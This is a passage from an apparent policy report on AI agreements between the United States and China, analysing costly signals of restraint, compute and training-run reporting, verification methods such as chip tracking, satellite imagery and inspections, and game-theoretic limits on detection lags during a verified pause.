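But the follower has to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the paper's model, the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and sends a costly signal. The follower then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, the leader gains overwhelming power and decides whether to dominate the follower.

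Suppose dominating the follower is worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing extra to a restrained one. A preventive war costs each state 3, and domination costs the follower 20. The effect of a signal depends on when the leader pays for it:

| Type of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation | Works if the cost is at least 10 |
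| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI respect other states' sovereignty | Fails |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | Fails |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Works if the cost is at least 10 |

A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 3 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 13, because it also expects to gain 10 by dominating the follower later. Accepting a sunk cost therefore doesn't prove good intentions. Tying-hands costs and reducible costs don't reveal the leader's intentions either, but if they are large enough, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping its promise.

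Reaching that size is difficult. A leader with overwhelming power may care little about its reputation, and a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a restrained government may become aggressive or voters may replace it.

In their calculation, the follower refrains from war only if the chance of such a change is at most the loss from war divided by the loss from domination, here 3/20 or 15%. This assumes that an aggressive successor would break the promise. But in the same model, a penalty of 10 would restrain the successor too, unless it valued domination at more than 10. A change of government is therefore most dangerous when the penalty is small or the new leaders value domination more highly.

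The 15% figure is also encouraging because the follower doesn't have to be certain that the leader will show restraint. If the follower initially puts the chance of being dominated at 25%, measures that lower this to 10% are enough to prevent a war in the example. Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, including regular diplomacy, stronger powers for Congress over the use of force, and instructions to AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm a rival that takes them as a sign that such weapons are coming.

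Patell and Guest's most concrete proposal for a reducible cost is to place American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The states would not have to set a date for returning the assets, after which the promise would lose its credibility. But they would still have to agree on how many chips were enough, and a powerful United States might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

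Patell and Guest also warn that the ability to make binding promises might help adversaries coerce the United States. A rival can't usefully demand a promise it would never believe. Once a state can bind itself, the rival can threaten to attack or stop cooperating unless that state accepts further limits. They therefore recommend developing commitment methods that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. The states could also write the limits into the agreement before the leader places any chips abroad, so new demands would require a new negotiation.

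### Equal duties and scaled duties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, and those states demanded something in return. Applying identical rules to every state would avoid complaints about unequal treatment, but identical rules can still burden one side more. Suppose the leader has compute equal to 10 million H100s and the follower has 1.5 million, roughly the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If both report their compute in bands of 1 million, the width of a band is 10% of the leader's compute and two thirds of the follower's, so the leader's report is more precise relative to its total.

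If both instead report in bands of 10%, the follower's band is only 150,000 wide, while the leader's is still 1 million. The leader could then hide an increase equal to two thirds of the follower's total. A percentage rule spreads the burden more evenly, but the follower would have good reason to ask for an absolute limit on the width of the leader's band. The thresholds for reporting training runs and accidents should be the same for both states, because a dangerous system is just as dangerous when it belongs to the weaker one.

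States can also balance duties by combining items that burden them differently. Suppose the leader gains 6 from hardware declarations and the follower loses 2, while the leader loses 3 from notices of training runs and the follower gains 5. Each state would reject the item that hurts it on its own, but both gain 3 from the combination. This side payment, made in information rather than technology, doesn't narrow the capability gap as long as the notices contain no methods. Either state can stop its half if the other stops.

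### Export controls and honest reporting

American chip controls are a large part of why declaring hardware is risky for China, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of its compute. Suppose the weaker state values an exchange of information as much as 10% of its compute, but could lose a third of its compute by reporting honestly. If it could hide the smuggled chips safely, it would report them only if it thought there was less than a 30% chance that the stronger state would use the report to cut off the supply.

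Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues more generally that export controls and supply-chain pressure can lead states to stay deliberately ambiguous, delaying commitments so they can keep access to several suppliers. The argument is theoretical and does not measure how controls affect reporting, but it fits the follower's incentives here.

The leader could promise not to use declarations to enforce its export controls. Its officials would find this promise hard to keep, since they can't forget what they have read, and American politicians might call it an amnesty for smugglers. Less precise declarations would limit the damage if the leader broke the promise.

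Another option is to reward reporting with easier access to chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would aim export controls mainly at states outside the agreement, which makes membership more attractive. But its members would also accept strict limits on AI development. In a plain information exchange without those limits, extra chips would help the follower catch up. Rented compute would be a safer reward because the leader could cut it off if the reports stopped, but the American chip rule of November 2026 takes the opposite approach.

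### States in between

The bargain may also depend on states that supply chips or host data centres. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering protection and money to key suppliers such as Taiwan, in return for secure supplies and stronger controls on competitors. That would strengthen the leader's position but could make the follower less willing to report.

Tran sees a different role for countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India, which have advanced technology and ties to both the United States and China. Where the two rivals can't credibly check each other, these countries could certify claims, translate between national rules and mediate. A host country could also hold chips in escrow, or confirm how much compute foreign companies rent in its data centres.

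These states have their own interests. Tran describes how they delay commitments and align selectively with each side to preserve their freedom of action. A host that reported its customers' use of compute might also lose those customers. It would have to withstand pressure from both Washington and Beijing, which probably rules out many of the countries that could otherwise serve as hosts.

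## Checking reports of computing power and training runs

Whoever checks a declaration, whether the rival state or an intermediary country, has to find out whether the reported facts are correct and whether anything is missing. If a state describes ten data centres accurately but leaves out an eleventh, an inspector who visits only those ten will find nothing wrong.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides both confirming a state's declaration and finding omissions from it into two parts. To confirm a declaration, the other side must establish that the state ran the computations it describes and that the resulting models have the properties the agreement requires. To find omissions, it must look for unreported work in known data centres and for unreported data centres. A state that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest, so the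 weakest check largely determines how good the whole system is.

An information exchange needs less checking than an agreement that limits AI, because nobody has to judge whether a model is allowed. If states report only their total compute, nobody has to know what the chips are doing either. If they also report training runs, chip use has to be checked, because a state could use declared chips for an undeclared run.

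There are six main ways to check:

| Check | What it can confirm | What it can find missing | Readiness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips a state bought | Chips without a known owner | Partly usable now | Low for states, higher for chip companies |
| Satellite and power data | That a site exists, and its rough size | Large undeclared sites | Usable now | Low for satellites, moderate for power records |
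| Site inspection | The number and type of chips | Chips at places inspectors may visit | Usable now, if states agree | High |
| Monitoring on or beside chips | How a state uses its chips | Unreported work at known sites | Mostly years away | High, unless devices keep the data secret |
| Re-running samples | That a declared training run took place | Nothing | Tested on small models | High |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything staff know | Almost anything staff know | Usable now | Moderate, but politically sensitive |

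### Chip records, satellites and power data

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. With these companies' cooperation, a monitor could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

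Outsiders can already trace most leading AI chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million worldwide, linked 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, nearly as many as the count attributes to China.

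Records are least useful for smuggled chips, which Barnett notes may leave no formal trail. He thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold. The records would also help the United States and China unequally. Most of the companies that hold them are in the United States or allied countries, so China would have to trust figures from its rival's side. The United States would learn little from them about the chips that China makes itself.

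Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW), and its cooling equipment looks too large for a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

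Electricity records can help a monitor find data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But the monitor needs the power company's cooperation, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern. Including smaller sites also greatly increases the number to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

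These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state tries to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Their 10 MW limit is based on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Epoch AI runs the largest public effort to check data center capacity. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers used satellite images and permits to check the capacity of 13 American sites independently of company announcements. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the database had grown to 86 sites by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 45% of the world's AI compute in November, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. The researchers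 found some Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a Meta site, so the search isn't exhaustive.

The database also covers China far less well than the United States. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a page based on Epoch AI's data, only three of the 86 sites are in China, because open sources there allow less verification. China could check much of an American declaration from public information, but the United States would depend more on its intelligence agencies to check a Chinese one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methods but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Two governments would need a shared method for reading the images before they could settle a dispute about what one shows.

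### Inspectors and monitoring devices

A satellite image doesn't show which chips are inside a building, but inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say states could start such inspections immediately, and that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

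Inspectors can check a sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 5% of the chips on a site's list are missing. If inspectors look for 60 chips chosen at random from the list, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A sample of 60 works about equally well whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. Sampling from the list wouldn't reveal extra chips in a hidden room. To find those, inspectors would need to examine the building's design, preferably during construction.

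Baker and colleagues nevertheless treat inspections and satellite images as supplements, because a state might never be asked about a site that nobody suspects. Inspections are also among the most intrusive checks, for the security reasons described earlier.

Remote checks might replace some visits. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds must be within about 600 kilometres of the server. Each chip signs its answers with a secret digital key, so a state that extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place.

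Showing how a state uses its chips is harder. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches:

- Security features inside the chip could record which program it ran and sign the record.
- Devices called network taps could copy some of the data passing between chips, so that a monitor could compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use or temperature, to estimate whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity.

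Features inside the chip would allow the most precise checks, but a determined state might defeat them. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers often can't repair such flaws once a chip has left the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

States could add sensors and some network taps to existing chips, but taps that cover all the traffic would require redesigned equipment. Sensors are simpler but less exact. High precision could require one for every chip, which means millions of devices, while using one for each rack of computers would give larger errors. Either state might suspect that the devices were being used to spy, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

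Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting what chips can do by grouping them, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could run a model to answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. In an information exchange, a state could voluntarily use this setup to show that certain chips aren't training a large model, without revealing any code. They think it would need only small changes to existing technology.

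In 2024 they also estimated that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Barnett wrote in 2026 that chip-monitoring technology still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and to withstand attacks by states. A negotiator should therefore be wary of an agreement that needs such devices from the start.

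### Re-running part of a training run

If a state says it trained a model in a certain way, a monitor can repeat small parts of the training and compare the results. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a version for checking scientific work:

1. The developer divides the training run into segments. It saves the model at the start and end of each, and notes which data it used.
2. It sends digital fingerprints of these records, using the kind of commitment described earlier.
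3. A random draw selects some segments. The random numbers don't exist until after the developer has sent the fingerprints, so it can't prepare only the segments that the monitor will check.
4. The monitor repeats those segments and measures how far its results are from the recorded ones, relative to how much the model changed during the segment.

The sampling rule for chips applies here too. If the developer invented 5% of the segments and each false one fails the test, checking 60 segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it invented only 1%, the monitor has to check about 300 for the same chance. For a run of 10^26 FLOP in 10,000 equal segments, repeating 60 of them takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 H100s.

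*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional repetition with quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and report that it added little work for the developer. It can also show whether the developer used a particular piece of training data. Leading models are far larger, and neither method was designed mainly for hostile states. Baker and colleagues warn that a state that never did the training might still produce records that pass the test, and that researchers need further tests to catch this.

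The monitor also needs the model, the code and the data, which are the leader's most valuable secrets. Both states would have to trust the data centre that repeats the work, and Scher and Thiergart think such a data centre would be very hard to create. Even perfect repetition wouldn't reveal runs that a state didn't declare. Re-running therefore seems too intrusive for what it would add to an exchange that covers only the dates and sizes of runs.

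### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who know about a secret project may report it even if technical monitoring misses it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on the published contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If 300 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If only 30 know, it falls to 26%. The chances are probably lower in a secret state project, because governments choose its staff for their loyalty and watch them.

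AI could also reduce the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken this kind of check, although some people would probably still build the data centres and lead the projects.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) recommends anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews could also reveal inconsistencies between people's accounts. Lie detectors are not reliable enough to settle a case, but Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation.

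*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use interviews by foreign inspectors mainly to spot-check what a government reports. It predicts that whistleblowers would come forward, because states would sign such an agreement only if many people feared AI. That reasoning is weaker for an agreement only to exchange information, which states might sign without such widespread fear. An engineer who told a foreign government about undeclared chips might also be prosecuted as a spy, unless the agreement protected such reports.

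### How ready the main studies think verification is

Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements on AI even very soon, but this would require strong political will and access to each other's sites, because most of the technical methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues also expect verification to become possible. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: features inside chips, network taps, sensors combined with re-running computations, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could detect every kind of violation in their framework. They found a plausible answer to each obstacle they identified, but warn that states could probably get around the technical layers today.

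Scher's 2026 paper is less certain. He examines 28 ways to check or support restrictions on AI research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated reviews of code and of how people use AI models. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. Barnett worries more about time. He thinks the spread of untracked chips and better training methods could make verification impossible, and that governments may not realise this is happening until it is too late to prevent it.

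The studies disagree partly because they cover AI work of different scales. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas Scher includes research that needs only a few chips. None of the four studies tests its methods in an exchange between governments. They rely on existing research and, in Baker and colleagues' case, 18 expert interviews. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI. They look for checks strong enough to enforce a halt, but weaker checks could be enough for an information exchange.

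### What a small error can hide

Even careful measurement leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one H100 chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run draws about 45 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has a capacity of about 946 MW. The secret run would use 4.8% of that, so a 5% error in the site's declared total could hide it.

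The H100 dates from 2022, and current hardware changes the result. The figures given earlier for Colossus 2 and Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia imply that Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It therefore needs about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kW at the Huawei site.

| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for the secret run | Share of site's capacity |
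|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 45 MW | 4.8% of Colossus 2 |
| Current chips at Colossus 2 | 0.8 kW | 26 MW | 2.8% of Colossus 2 |
| Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia | 2.1 kW | 67 MW | 40% of the Huawei site |

These figures are rough, partly because the two sites' totals may not count cooling in the same way. But the difference is large. The same run would take up a small part of the biggest American site and much of a large Chinese one. The problem is also growing, because Epoch AI found that the power of the largest data centre doubles every ten months. A 5% error at the largest site is about 47 MW today and, at that rate, would be 95 MW in ten months.

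The same happens with national totals. If the United States has 72% of the 20.2 million chips, it has about 14.5 million. If each chip counts as one H100, a 5% error in the US total is 725,000 chips, enough for a 90-day run of 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A 5% error in China's total of 1.12 million is 56,000 chips, enough for 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period. To rule out the 32,000-chip run, checks would have to be accurate to about 0.2% in the United States and 2.9% in China. The leader would therefore have to accept much more exact monitoring to give the follower the same assurance.

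A 5% error is more useful to a state that cheats if it always points the same way. If a meter reads too high on some days and too low on others, the errors largely cancel out over 90 days, and a steady secret load becomes visible. Taking more measurements won't remove an error that always points the same way, such as one caused by a wrong assumption about how much power a declared job needs, so a negotiator should ask about these errors in particular.

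### When an alarm is false

Checks can also make an honest state look guilty. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. Its check detects cheating 80% of the time, but also gives a false alarm for 5% of honest states. In 1,000 such cases, 100 states cheat and cause 80 alarms, while 900 are honest and cause 45. Of the 125 alarms, 45 are false, so there is a 36% chance that an accused state is honest. If the monitor initially thinks the chance of cheating is only 2%, the chance that an accused state is honest rises to 75%.

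More checks can help or hurt, depending on how many alarms the monitor requires before it acts. The table assumes six independent checks, all as accurate as the one above, and an initial suspicion of 10%.

| When the monitor acts | Chance that it acts against a cheating state | Chance that it acts against an honest state | Chance that a state it acts against is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any alarm | Over 99.9% | 26% | 70% |
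| After at least two alarms | 99.8% | 3.3% | 23% |
| After at least three alarms | 98% | 0.2% | 2% |

If one alarm is enough for an accusation, an honest state is much more likely to be falsely accused under six checks than under one. A monitor that requires three of the six to raise an alarm almost never accuses an honest state and still catches nearly every cheating one. In practice, the checks wouldn't be fully independent. A secret military site unrelated to AI might show up in satellite images, power records and interviews at once, and a state able to evade one check may be able to evade several.

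A first alarm should therefore lead to questions rather than a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then use more intrusive checks there. If the evidence was still unclear, the monitor could demand that the state pause some of its computers, or impose a partial penalty. States would have to agree on these steps in advance, so that a broken meter didn't cause a diplomatic crisis.

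### What compute records leave out

Even a complete record of a state's compute would not fully show how capable its AI is. Better algorithms can produce a better model from the same chips, and developing them often takes little compute. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

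Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a state that wants to use a new method in a leading model will usually need many chips to test it, and those tests should appear in the records. A monitor can also compare a state's models with its declared compute. If the models are much better than the compute should allow, the state may have hidden chips, found better methods or copied a rival's model. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Scher cautions that researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities well enough for the comparison to prove that a state has hidden chips.

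Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Seven sites with about 4,600 chips each could provide the 32,000 chips in the example, and each would stay below the 10 MW above which satellites can reliably detect a site. Training across distant sites is harder, but leading AI companies keep publishing more efficient ways to do it. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips rather than buildings. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual data traffic between sites, though a skilled state might disguise it.

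Notices of training runs also don't cover how a state uses a finished model. Developers can make some models perform better by letting them work longer on each problem, and models that automate AI research could speed up progress without any new large training run. A declaration of total compute would include the chips involved but wouldn't show what they were used for.

Supporters of compute monitoring accept that it can't work forever. Baker and colleagues argue that it is still less intrusive than the alternatives, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space to track. In their view, its purpose is to watch the most advanced projects while governments prepare defences against AI abilities that will later spread. Barnett wants governments to prolong this period by keeping chip production concentrated and by offering small buyers remote access instead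 of chips. Keeping production concentrated would be hard to combine with an information exchange between the United States and China, since it means denying China the equipment to make its own advanced chips.

Monitoring also becomes harder as the reporting threshold falls. The agreement on superintelligence mentioned above would require monitoring of groups of 16 H100s, far below the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find. An information exchange could start with a threshold of 10,000. A state that relied on one undeclared site just below that threshold would need more than nine months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, compared with 90 days on 32,000 chips.

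## Working out whether the agreement lasts

A state that hides a nine-month training run risks discovery by its rival before the run finishes. That risk deters it only if it expects to lose more from discovery than it gains from cheating until then. In the repeated game described at the start, each state discovers cheating by the next round. In practice, detection can take many months, because a first alarm should lead to questions rather than a penalty.

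### How long cheating can stay hidden

Suppose two states exchange reports every month. A state gets R a month from honest exchange, T a month while it cheats undetected, and P a month after the exchange collapses. Its rival discovers the cheating after k months and then stops reporting for good. The discount factor δ is again the weight a state gives to next month's payoff, which here is the state's patience multiplied by the chance that the race is still going on.

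Honesty is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings T for k months and P from then on, which is worth

T × (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + P × δ^k/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that honesty is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With k = 1 and the payoffs used earlier (4 for cheating, 3 for honesty and 1 after a collapse), this gives the same threshold of one third. A longer lag makes δ^k smaller and the condition harder to meet. The longest lag that still keeps a state honest is the logarithm of the right-hand side divided by the logarithm of δ.

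Suppose two states have unequal capabilities and either would get a payoff of 5 from cheating. The follower gets 4 from honest exchange and 1 after the agreement collapses. The leader gets 3 and 2, because it learns less from the reports and can manage without them. Both value next month's payoff at 99% of this month's and see a 5% chance each month that the race ends, so the discount factor δ is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

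| Situation | Longest lag for the leader | Longest lag for the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 5% monthly chance that the race ends | 6.6 months | 22.6 months |
| 10% monthly chance that the race ends | 3.5 months | 12.0 months |
| 5%, plus a 2% monthly chance that the exchange collapses for another reason | 5.0 months | 17.0 months |
| 5%, but the rival resumes reporting after a year | 3.8 months | 15.3 months |

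The third row could represent false alarms or a new government that dislikes the agreement. Either makes honesty less valuable, because an honest state may lose the exchange anyway. The fourth row matters because the threat of permanent collapse is doubtful. Both states do better with the exchange than without it, so they would eventually be tempted to restart it. A state that expects this has less to fear from being caught cheating.

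In every row, the follower has to discover cheating by the leader much sooner than the leader has to discover cheating by the follower. With quarterly reports, a leader that starts cheating just after one report has three months until the next. If the follower then needs two months to notice that the figures don't fit and two more to hear and reject the leader's explanation, the lag between cheating and discovery is seven months, which is slightly too long. Monthly reports would cut it to five.

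Cheating isn't usually discovered on a fixed date, though. If a cheating state has the same chance of being caught each month, the leader stays honest when that chance is at least 13%, and the follower stays honest when it is at least 2%.

The formula also assumes that nobody knows which month will be the last. If the agreement expires on a fixed date, a state that starts cheating less than k months before that date faces no punishment. Its rival foresees this and has less reason to report honestly in the months before, and in this simple game the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first. An exchange with regular reviews and no expiry date avoids the problem.

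### When cheating changes how the race ends

We have assumed so far that a state's payoff at the end of the race is the same whether or not it cheated. But a state that hides a training run probably hopes that doing so will increase that payoff.

The formula can include this by multiplying what a state gains at the end of the race by the monthly chance that the race ends, and adding the result to the monthly payoff. Suppose a state that is still cheating undetected when the race ends gets 20 more than an honest one. At a 5% monthly chance, this adds 1 to T, and the limit falls from 6.6 months to 4.7 for the leader and from 22.6 to 14.9 for the follower. If the chance doubles to 10%, the same prize adds 2 to T, and the limits fall to 1.9 and 6.0 months. A faster race now weakens the incentive to be honest in two ways, because the states expect the agreement to benefit them for less time and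 the prize for cheating to come sooner.

The agreement is harder to sustain if the cheater keeps its advantage after discovery, because P then also rises by 1. The leader then gets 3 from collapse, the same as from honest exchange, so it loses nothing by cheating even if it is discovered immediately. The follower's limit is 11.3 months.

The correction can also work the other way. If secret development with few precautions makes a disaster more likely, the cheater may expect a worse end than an honest state would. An end worse by 10 lowers T to 4.5 and raises the leader's limit to 8.3 months.

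*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that try not to run ahead of safety research, and shows how one can gain a lasting advantage. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new abilities for a fixed lag, a cheater's rival reacts only after the lag ends. Both then race at the same top speed, so the cheater keeps its head start. If safety research moves at half the speed of full development, a six-month lag gives the cheater a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

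How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, they race however short the lag is. If it is intermediate, they can hold back as long as the lag stays below a limit. If it is high, they can hold back at any lag, because racing is a bad idea even if the rival doesn't notice.

The table puts illustrative numbers into their formula. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 36%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, firms discount the future at 10% a year, and the danger is the same however far AI is ahead of safety research.

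| Yearly rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which both can hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any |

The model's players are identical firms that care only about profit, so the months in the table don't apply to states. But the table does show that small differences in perceived danger can matter more than large improvements in monitoring. Under the model's assumptions, two governments that put the yearly risk at 2% would race even if they saw everything immediately, while at 5% they could tolerate a monitoring delay of more than a year without racing.

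Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the firms see each other's progress immediately and the danger isn't high enough to rule out racing. They show that a threat to race forever can then sustain restraint if and only if each firm prefers joint restraint to a joint race at every later level of capability. So a firm that will prefer to race once its AI is good enough can't credibly promise restraint today.

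### The time left to respond

Under the payoffs in the first table, a leader can rely on the follower's honesty even if it would take 22 months to discover a lie. But if the follower lied anyway, it might overtake the leader before the leader found out. The detection lag plus the time needed to act on a discovery must therefore also be shorter than the response window.

The economist Li Gan calculates this window in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper of November 2026. Gan studies a verified pause, in which two states stop making their AI more capable, continue their safety research and let each other verify that they are doing so. A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, inspired the paper. In that scenario, the United States and China pause in 2035 and start again in 2040.

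A follower that secretly breaks the pause advances in two ways. One is its own research. The other is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share b of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

(1/b) × ln(1 + b × G/a)

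months. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own research. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stands still. For both figures to hold, diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

The full model adds growth in computing power. Neither state improves its AI during the pause, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute, so the speed at which a state could do research doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating has the same gap to close but can do its own research twice as fast. A follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated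 after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

The leader therefore has less time to respond to cheating, even though its lead looks unchanged. A monitoring system that finds cheating within ten months is good enough on the first day of the agreement, but a year later it would find the cheating only after the follower had caught up.

### What each state will pay for monitoring

A shorter window calls for more monitoring, and Gan uses a game to work out when monitoring becomes too great a burden. Each state values survival at 1 and full control of AI at a further 4. The states would share that control equally after a pause or an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

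| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and the rival never answers | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but monitoring means that if one state cheats, the other may find out within the response window and restart its own programme. The threat to restart is believable because the other state gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. A cheater gets 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and 3.2 if not. Pausing honestly gives 2.5, which is at least as good as cheating, on average, when the chance of being caught in time is 32% or more.

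Gan measures monitoring by its intensity m, the average number of times a month that it would reveal a secret programme. The chance of a discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w), so deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383/w

where 0.383 is the logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0). This sets a minimum. The maximum comes from the participation condition. Monitoring costs each state 27 × m, and a successful pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept an intensity above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Cooperation is possible only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either state gains from the pause.

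The minimum and maximum meet when the window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause:

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both states would do better by racing, which pays 1.0.

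In this model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating gives little protection if deterrence fails. At that level, a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Even the most monitoring that both states would pay for on the first day would miss about half of all breakouts. To miss only one in ten, they would need six times the minimum. A government that isn't sure its rival will calculate as the model assumes would want far more than the minimum, and might not be able to afford it.

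### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

The date depends heavily on what Gan assumes:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
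| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

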